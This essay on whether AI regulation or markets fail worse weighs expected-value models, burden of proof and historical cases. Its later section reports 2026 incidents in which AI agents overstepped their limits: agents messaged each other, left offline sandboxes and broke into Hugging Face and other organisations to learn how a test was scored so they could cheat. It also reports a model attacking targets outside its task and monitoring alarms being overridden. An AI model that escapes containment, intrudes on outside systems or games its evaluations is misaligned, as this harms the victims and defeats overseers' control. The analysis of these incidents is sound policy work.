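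Kokotajlo also defended the form of his argument by comparing regulation to surgery. A surgeon may reasonably operate on a patient who will probably die otherwise, even if the operation often goes badly. The comparison shows that Ngo cannot reject every argument of that form. But surgeons have records of similar patients who did and did not have the operation, and nobody has such records for laws on superhuman AI.

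Another commenter, cousin_it, applied Tabarrok's complaint about shortsighted politicians to companies, which "only care about their own profit in the next quarter". Tabarrok answered with the example of a retiring farmer who looks after his soil to protect its sale price, though he granted that companies' incentives were "very misaligned in important ways". cousin_it objected that democracy would be pointless if politicians followed only their own interests, and argued that voters can elect people who represent their longer-term interests. Voters can do this, but Healy and Malhotra's evidence on disaster spending suggests that they rarely reward politicians for preventing disasters.

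The disagreement was partly about which regulation to compare with the market. Kokotajlo wanted specific measures rather than more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do and to publish their reasons for expecting those systems to behave. At the other extreme, he suggested moving all AGI research into a single United Nations project. He would also have welcomed a pause, partly because he thought it would be harder to capture than more complicated rules. He feared that rules based on testing would end up exempting the big companies that most needed to stop, and said this fear was part of why he left OpenAI.

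In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes its central element as a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China, which Kokotajlo calls the "least bad" plan he knows of. He is still arguing by comparison with the alternatives, but spreading power addresses Ngo's fear of totalitarianism better than a single United Nations project would. Spreading power may also make the slowdown harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more developers to watch.

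### A law that usually fails

A simple model shows how regulation could fail most of the time and still be worth having. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 10% without regulation. A proposed law has a 30% chance of halving that risk, a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of raising it by 3 percentage points. The last column shows the same law when the risk without regulation is only 1%.

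| What the law does | Probability | Risk afterwards, from 10% | Risk afterwards, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 0.3 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Backfires | 0.2 | 13% | 4% |
| Average | | 9.1% | 1.45% |

If the initial risk is 10%, the law lowers it by 0.9 points on average, even though the law fails 70% of the time. With eight billion people alive, that saves 72 million lives in expectation. A backfire would have to add 7.5 points, instead of 3, to cancel the law's average benefit. But if the initial risk is 1%, the same law raises it by 0.45 points on average, which means 36 million more deaths in expectation. The law does more good than harm only if the initial risk is above 4%.

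People who agree about how often governments fail can still disagree about an AI law. Two critics can also agree that the law has a 20% chance of backfiring but disagree about what would happen if it did. Both sides like to count past failures with other dangerous technologies, but the counts are not enough without a measure of how bad each failure was.

The model assumes that a backfire adds the same 3 points whatever the initial risk. This is plausible if the law creates a new danger, such as a government that uses its control of AI to crush opposition. It is less plausible for Ngo's other fear, that governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. If the initial risk is low because AI is fairly easy to make safe, it matters less who builds it, so that kind of backfire should add less risk. If a backfire instead raised the risk by three-tenths of its initial level, the law would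 help even at an initial risk of 1%, though only by 0.09 points.

When the initial risk is very high, a backfire can't raise it much. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90% could still favor a law that has a 30% chance of halving the risk, even if it fails the other 70% of the time and every failure makes extinction certain. The failures add 7 percentage points to the average risk, while the chance of success subtracts 13.5. This explains why very pessimistic people seem so unconcerned about bad regulation. Garrabrant's advice is aimed at them, because if the true risk is 1%, the law they support may be what causes extinction.

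### What people lose by waiting

The law may also delay AI that would cure diseases. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Tabarrok's post, argued that a one-year pause should reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, because about 0.7% of people died each year before the Covid-19 pandemic. Kokotajlo accepted that number for people who care mainly about those alive today.

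On that measure, the law in the example passes if it delays AI by one year, because it lowers the risk by 0.9 points. It fails if the delay is longer than about 15 months. However, Barnett's number is for the worst case for delay, in which AI would otherwise prevent every death during that year. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the law could delay it for nearly 13 years before the losses outweighed the gain. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from living.

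Barnett and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much a pause would achieve. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk of a bad outcome at not much more than 10%, so he found it hard to believe that any policy could help that much. Agreeing about how politicians behave would not have settled this dispute. Kokotajlo told Semafor in 2026 that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", but that people who want the benefits of growth "need to avoid the risks involved".

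### Who has to prove what?

When nobody knows the true numbers, the comparison depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Many libertarians would put it on the government because government uses force, while supporters of regulation would put it on developers because they expose other people to danger.

The right standard of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is at least 95% sure. If allowing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one, a regulator should block any model that has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. A critic can accept this arithmetic and still object that officials will misuse the power to block models. The calculation should then include the harm from that misuse.

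Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that if governments demand too much evidence before regulating, they will systematically neglect some risks. Their warning is a good answer to Cochrane's demand for a documented market failure, because nobody can document a catastrophe that has never happened. But Higgs could apply the same reasoning to government power, since nobody can prove in advance that an AI agency will become oppressive.

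The burden of proof should also depend on the measure. A duty to publish test results costs little and produces evidence that both sides need, so its supporters should not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. Supporters of a worldwide ban should have to prove much more. The side with the burden of proof need not supply all the evidence itself. A government that has to justify blocking a model can still order the developer to hand over its test results.

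### When both mistakes are permanent

The risk of irreversible harm shifts some of the burden onto developers. If a disclosure law turns out to be useless, Congress can repeal it after four years of needless paperwork. Extinction can't be undone, so it makes sense to risk the temporary mistake rather than the permanent one.

However, some government power may also be permanent. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, the commenter Rudi C wrote that human extinction would be better than "a totalitarian stagnant state", and argued that people pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Wei Dai replied that he arguably had, and that he supported a pause partly because AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely. RussellThor reported a view that the Soviet Union would have survived if it had had the computers of 2020. Wei Dai called this pure speculation, and RussellThor admitted he had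 not seen a detailed argument for it.

Suppose we change the earlier model slightly, so that without a treaty the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of permanent dictatorship is 5%, leaving an 85% chance of avoiding both. A treaty cuts the risk of extinction to 5% but raises the risk of dictatorship to 12%, leaving an 83% chance of avoiding both. Someone who counts only extinction will call the treaty a success. Someone who thinks dictatorship is as bad as extinction should oppose the treaty, but someone who thinks dictatorship is half as bad should narrowly support it.

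The main concern in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by a supporter of restraint, is that many international schemes to hold back AI would concentrate power. The danger is greater if a scheme lets safety research continue and allows stronger systems later, because someone then has to control the research and decide when to proceed.

Most proposed rules are far less drastic. More than half of the American agencies in Lewis's study had closed within about 50 years, so an ordinary licensing agency is not permanent in the way extinction is. Control of an army or a mass surveillance system is more worrying, because rulers can use it to stop voters from taking that control away.

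In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulation for now while they build capacity, so that they don't commit to either mistake too early. They argue that some policies would make AI safer without much effect on innovation. This approach depends on clear warnings coming before a catastrophe and officials responding in time, so it works badly if the first clear warning is a system that nobody can stop. A president could also misuse the new capacity, so even this cautious approach needs legal limits.

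## How often have regulators and markets failed with other dangerous technologies?

There are no past laws on superhuman AI to study, so critics and supporters of regulation both cite what happened with other dangerous products. Critics tend to mention drugs and nuclear power, while supporters mention leaded petrol and the ozone layer.

### Winston's review

Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution, made the broadest attempt to add up this history in *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (2006). He collected some thirty years of published research on American policies, mostly federal, that were meant to correct market failures. They ranged from antitrust law and farm supports to workplace safety, pollution control and highways. He found few clear successes. He concluded that government failure may cost the country considerably more than market failure does, and put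 the cost of government failure at hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

He found that inspections and fines by the federal workplace safety agency prevented only about 2–3% of injuries. Compulsory insurance for injured workers, which charges firms higher premiums if they have more accidents, seems to have done much more to improve safety, since job deaths might be up to a third higher without it. He also found that Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, spent 95% of its money on removing 0.5% of the cancer risk at its sites. Its median cost per life saved was $388 million.

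But Winston defines government failure broadly, to include both policies that should never have existed and policies that did more good than harm but cost more than necessary. He calls the second kind expensive successes, and much air pollution control may belong in that group. Someone whose only alternative is no law should still prefer an expensive success.

Most of the losses he could quantify also have little to do with safety. The definite annual figures in his summary total $66 billion to $82 billion, and all of them come from farm supports, trade barriers and badly priced roads, airports and public transport. He is less hostile to rules against externalities, the harms that people impose on others, which would include an AI catastrophe. He says externalities "have caused serious social problems justifying government intervention".

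Winston admits that academics may be biased towards criticising government, and that nobody had measured how many people drug regulation saved from harmful medicines. He also omits climate change, partly because the United States had no climate tax to assess. A review of existing policies leaves out the dangers that governments ignored.

Official totals look much better. In a 2017 draft report, the White House budget office put the annual benefits of major federal rules from the previous ten years at $219–695 billion and their costs at $59–88 billion. These figures rely on the agencies' own estimates, usually made before the rules took effect. Winston mostly avoided government studies because they can be biased and have not faced scholarly review, but his total leaves out benefits that are hard to measure.

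Winston has not softened his view since. *Market Corrections Not Government Interventions* (Winston, 2025) examines how markets might repair government's failures. In the introduction, excerpted in Econbrowser's *Clifford Winston* (2025), he advises caution before recommending any intervention, because policies often fail and governments rarely reform them, whereas markets may correct themselves in the long run. His example is a new company that undercuts a monopolist. That market has time to correct itself because customers survive a few years of high prices.

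### Drugs

The drug thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies in the early 1960s, mainly in Europe and Australia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under a law that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it. Congress responded to the disaster abroad by passing a stricter law in 1962, which also required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the 180-day limit on the agency's decisions.

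Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the 1962 drug law reduced the number of new drugs. New chemical formulas reaching the market fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman built a model of drug introductions from data up to 1962, based mainly on the size of the drug market. It predicted about 41 a year afterwards, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. Britain, which had not passed the same law, provided a rough check. America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

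The loss would have been worthwhile if most of the missing drugs were useless, but Peltzman found that they probably were not, because useless drugs made up about the same share of new drugs before and after the law. Even before 1962, drugs that experts judged ineffective lost about 13% of their market share each year as doctors learned from experience. He estimated that the law's net harm to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. That paper does not cover drug safety, but he reports that a companion study of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs increased the estimated net harm.

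Winston thinks delays in approving drugs "undoubtedly cost thousands of lives", and a Cato Institute (2024) article calls the 1962 law a worse tragedy than thalidomide. Peltzman's evidence supports much of this criticism, but regulation also had a success in this case. The United States avoided most of the harm that thalidomide did elsewhere because it already required permission before sale.

Capture does not explain the 1962 drug law well either. Peltzman found it hard to see the law as a disguised cartel, because consumers lost but drug companies gained little. A more likely explanation is that officials get more blame for a harmful drug than for the lack of a useful one.

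Later research found that the FDA was too strict with some drugs and too lax with others. A standard trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving bad drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones. According to the working paper of the same title, the standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, and the best threshold would be 27.9%. The standard is too lax for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. A more serious case of laxity was the painkiller Vioxx, which may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004.

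The FDA also improved. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. It approved 259 new drugs in the next eight years, up from 170 in the previous eight. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) cites research finding that the 1992 reforms did little harm to safety. But it also reports that the agency long ignored its legal deadline of 180 days for decisions on generic drugs. In 2015 the median approval took 42 months.

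Mulligan adds a harm that Peltzman did not count. While people wait for an approved treatment, some take remedies outside the FDA's control that may be neither safe nor effective, as happened before the Covid-19 vaccines arrived. If a government held back a carefully tested AI model, some customers would similarly turn to foreign or downloadable models with weaker safeguards.

### Oil rigs and airliners

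In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. The Third Bit blog post *Regulatory Capture* calls the agency that oversaw offshore drilling, the Minerals Management Service, a textbook example of capture. Federal investigators had found that its staff accepted meals and gifts from oil companies. The agency also collected billions of dollars a year from offshore leases and royalties, so it had a reason to keep drilling going even if every inspector was honest. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new bodies.

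The example supports critics who expect capture, but it does not suggest the rig would have been safer without a regulator. The presidential commission on the spill reported that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy ministry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The gap in death rates suggests that the choice of regulator matters, though other differences may explain part of it. The prospect of a huge bill also had not made BP, which owned the well, careful enough to prevent the spill, for which it eventually paid about $65 billion.

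Airlines have a much better record. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Regulation does not explain the whole decline, since jet engines improved and airlines lose customers after a crash. But investigators have studied crashes for decades, and regulators have turned many of the lessons into rules for every airline.

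The later period includes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing did not tell the agency how powerful the software had become. Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. It therefore had a strong reason to withhold any fact that might lead the FAA to require that training, as Laffont and Tirole's theory would predict.

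### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best example of a technology whose strict safety rules may have caused deaths. Per unit of electricity, it has killed far fewer people than coal, even counting Chernobyl. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that it prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. More reactors could have prevented more deaths, but American utilities cancelled over 100 orders.

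Regulation was only one of the reasons American utilities cancelled planned reactors. Many cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as supervising workers. Safety rules may have caused some of those costs, so the regulators' share is hard to separate. Germany's decision to close working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident is a clearer example of excessive caution, because coal replaced much of their output.

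Japan's own regulator had been too lax. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. At Chernobyl, the Soviet state built, ran and inspected the reactors itself. Critics of government can cite both the needless caution and the accidents, but the remedies for them are opposite.

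### Lead and ozone

General Motors and its partners began selling leaded petrol in 1923, because lead stopped engines from knocking. The following year, several workers died at plants making the additive. Sales stopped while a government committee investigated, then resumed after the committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe.

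The market did not correct the harm from leaded gasoline, because drivers could not see the damage and most of it fell on other people's children. The US government began to limit lead in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution rules. The average lead level in young American children's blood fell by about 80% between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Winston counts the tradable permits that refineries used in the phase-out among government's successes, because they saved hundreds of millions of dollars. But the government acted about fifty years after the first deaths, and for much of that time it had relied on the industry's scientists.

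Governments moved faster on the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, might destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. They signed before scientists had settled what caused the hole, and tightened the limits as the evidence improved. Every UN member has since joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

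DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted at first but came to support an international limit. It was working on substitutes and did not want American restrictions that did not apply to its foreign rivals. The treaty worked even though DuPont was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, a firm that supports regulation because it stands to gain from it.

### Why there is no failure rate

| Result | Case | What went wrong or right | Does it favour the objection? |
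|---|---|---|---|
| Too lax | Deepwater Horizon | The agency earned revenue from the drilling it inspected | Yes on capture, no on leaving firms alone |
| Too lax | 737 MAX | The FAA depended on Boeing's staff and facts | Yes on capture and knowledge, no on leaving firms alone |
| Too lax | Fukushima | Regulators colluded with the operator | Yes on capture, no on leaving firms alone |
| Too strict | American drugs after 1962 | Officials took blame for bad drugs, not missing ones | Yes |
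| Too strict | Nuclear power in America and Germany | Fear of accidents outweighed the harm from coal | Partly |
| Too late | Leaded petrol | The industry controlled the research | No, though government shared the blame |
| Successful | Thalidomide in America | Companies needed permission before sale | No |
| Successful | Airline safety | Investigators and regulators learned from crashes | Mostly no |
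| Successful | Ozone layer | A treaty bound a few producers | No |

The nine cases in this table do not give a reliable failure rate. Most are famous because critics or supporters of regulation used them to prove a point, and a different list would give a different rate. Disasters that a regulator prevents also leave hardly any record. Thalidomide is an exception, because other countries sold the drug and the results there showed what the regulator had prevented.

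The cases also have no common unit. Aviation could count as one success, as the two 737 MAX crashes or as billions of safe flights, and a count of headlines would include only the crashes. Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019. At the 1968–77 death rate, about 12,900 of them would have died, compared with about 330 at the 2018–22 rate. If regulators deserve only a tenth of the credit for that difference, they save over 1,200 lives a year, more than three times the number killed in the two MAX crashes.

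It can be hard to tell whether even a single agency has failed. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive examined whether the FDA was too quick to approve drugs or too quick to reject them, and found "no obvious way to decide who is right". Applying an old agency's record to a new one also requires some idea of why the old agency failed. In an otherwise approving review for the Independent Institute, Yandle notes that one of Winston's later books does not discuss theories of government.

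### How far the cases apply to AI

| Technology | Firms to watch | Pace of change | Chances to learn from small accidents | Can the worst harm be repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Hundreds | About a decade per drug | Good, through trials | Withdrawal stops it, but the dead stay dead |
| Offshore drilling | Dozens | Years | Fair | Mostly, over decades |
| Airliners | Two main makers | Years | Very good | No, but each crash is limited |
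| Nuclear power | Dozens | Decades | Fair | Partly, over generations |
| Leaded petrol | A few suppliers | Decades | Poor, because the harm was hidden | The exposure stops, but damage to children lasts |
| CFCs | A few large producers | Decades | Poor, but scientists could measure the damage | Yes, by about 2066 |
| Frontier AI | A few | Months | Good for misuse and minor failures | Not if people lose control for good |

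The drug cases apply best to a licensing agency for AI. Such an agency would face the same lopsided blame, and AI's speed would make delay more harmful. The FDA took 42 months on a 180-day deadline, so Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days might not stay that short. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma: governments can shape a technology easily while its effects are uncertain, but by the time the effects are clear, changing course is hard. The dilemma matters less for drugs, because trials reveal many of their effects before sale. But a drug regulator's worst mistake harms only the people who take the medicine, so the drug record does not show how much delay would be worth accepting to prevent extinction.

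The ozone treaty has more in common with a limit on frontier AI. Both concern a few producers and a danger to people everywhere, and officials can enforce a cap without judging each product. But companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, and no army needed more CFCs than its rivals. Nothing comparable would replace a more capable AI system, so governments would have a stronger reason to cheat.

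Boeing's case is probably the closest parallel to AI. In both industries, a few companies understand their products far better than the regulator does, they are racing each other, and some of the danger lies in software whose behaviour outsiders cannot easily predict. The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 gave governments a warning before anything worse happened, but it helps only if they act on it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

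## How have companies and governments handled AI risk so far?

AI's safety record is far shorter than aviation's, but it now includes accidents. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the incidents have had no significant consequences so far. Governments were also starting to use their powers over AI by then, so we can ask whether both companies and governments saw the danger, acted in time, told the people affected and kept their promises.

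### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The most serious incident began in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was training research models it did not plan to release. It intended its agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves) to work separately and offline, but they began leaving each other messages and got onto the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed.

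Within days the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, about eight weeks after the first warning. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's summary of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and 700 that joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

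OpenAI gained nothing from this. The company had a version of the knowledge problem, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet the agents rarely gave up. Competition may have contributed too, since OpenAI resumed testing within four days of the outage, but that is a guess about motive.

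Anthropic took longer to notice its own breaches. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says the company declined to identify them. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the faulty tests went back to April. Both companies failed to see what their own models were doing, even though they employ many people who worry about dangerous AI.

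### What British officials found

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar danger when it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, before release and with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulated, so no real system was at risk.

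This counts against the claim that officials cannot know enough to be useful. The institute had no product to sell, and it measured whether a new model was more likely than an old one to exceed its instructions, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release the new one. However, the institute needed OpenAI's cooperation and had no power to stop the release. The public learned of the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began giving customers access to Astra. The figures also don't show how often the public version would misbehave with its safeguards on.

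On the same day, OpenAI halted the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Nothing published so far shows that the British tests influenced this decision.

### Who told whom?

OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after making the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July, so OpenAI could not have kept its role secret for long. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Anthropic behaved better, since it searched its own records and announced what it found.

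OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government that OpenAI agents had got into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) includes the case in its incident tracker. A company has a motive to delay such a report, because it can first finish its own inquiry and prepare its defence. Until the company reports the breach, the victim doesn't know to check for damage.

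OpenAI did let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They also say that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment. But OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Their agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's plans to prevent another.

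According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require investigators to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* compares this with the access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident. He suggests the law should require such access if companies won't grant it voluntarily after a serious incident. Airlines became safer partly because they could not choose which parts of a crash investigation to open to outsiders.

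A legal duty to report incidents does not keep regulators fully informed. AI developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports but that her officials learned of some incidents from the press. She adds that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This supports the objection about knowledge, although her officials would have known even less without the duty.

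### How fast did governments act?

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order changes. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

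The Commission has so far used these powers to request information. It sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some leading developers had to explain their security, outside testing and monitoring. More than 30 companies received a different request, about copyright and their training data. The second group is larger partly because few companies build the most dangerous models. But the difference also fits the warning that an AI regulator with a broad remit will spend much of its time on the concerns of other industries, in this case publishers and other copyright owners.

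By mid-October, the Commission had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of the summer's incidents insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. By early December, no fine on a model developer was publicly known.

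The Commission may not have jurisdiction. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and all these incidents happened during training or testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the Act doesn't apply to a model during testing, but argues that it does once the model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and a court may have to decide. European legislators wrote rules for products that companies sell, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack.

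Officials also have political reasons to be careful. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months have passed. That is not long for a fair investigation, but in about the same time OpenAI suffered the breach, investigated it, paused some training, released one new model and shelved another.

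The American government has relied mainly on a voluntary agreement and existing law. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Alabama's attorney general has also demanded documents from OpenAI.

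These inquiries need no new AI law, which supports the view that general laws are enough. But they began after the first breaches, when investigators can only punish a company or deter the next mistake. That may be adequate for a stolen file, but it would not help after an accident that nobody survived.

### Promises

Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) describes how Anthropic dropped one of its best-known commitments in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

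This is better evidence of the effect of competition than the Hugging Face attack is. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explains why a company might behave this way. Suppose its leaders think advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. They would expect stopping alone to lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. The reasoning is sound if they are in fact the most careful. But if the rival's leaders believe the same about themselves, both companies will race, even if each would have preferred a slowdown that bound them both.

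Anthropic has still held back, to some disadvantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise scathing about the company, reports Amodei's claim that it withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In November he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model until January at the earliest. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some finished models and restricted its own use of one.

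Outsiders cannot confirm much of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just reached a natural break between models. Another replied that employees would be tempted to expose a fake pause. Moving more than 100 employees to safety and security, on top of the dozens already moved, would also be a lot to do just to disguise a gap in the schedule. But Anthropic was at or near the front when it showed this restraint, so its actions are compatible with the weaker promise of February and don't show what it would do if it were behind.

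OpenAI paused too, suspending part of its training for two weeks in August and keeping its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The pause did not fix the problem. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training again reached an outside service without permission, after which OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the more expensive decision, since a company earns nothing from a finished model it can't sell.

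Reputation seems to have some influence on how AI companies handle risk. OpenAI listened when its researchers objected to a release, and Amodei writes that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when they lose recruits over the difference. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a major share index was adding the company that day and some funds had to buy the shares.

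Governments have also put off commitments. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delays support critics who expect governments to be slow, but they have little to do with frontier models, because the rules for those went ahead on time.

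The same package of amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, and that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps the same day. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into sexual images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The EU acted within a year on a harm that had identifiable victims and caused public outrage, while delaying duties meant to prevent less visible harms. We would expect this pattern from Kuran and Sunstein's work on public fear.

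### Would companies have held back anyway?

The companies that paused were acting under threat of regulation, so markets don't deserve all the credit. By the end of July, members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act and proposed a legal power to shut models down, the FTC's inquiry was under way, and the EU was about to gain the power to fine. Nearly all the restraint described here came after that.

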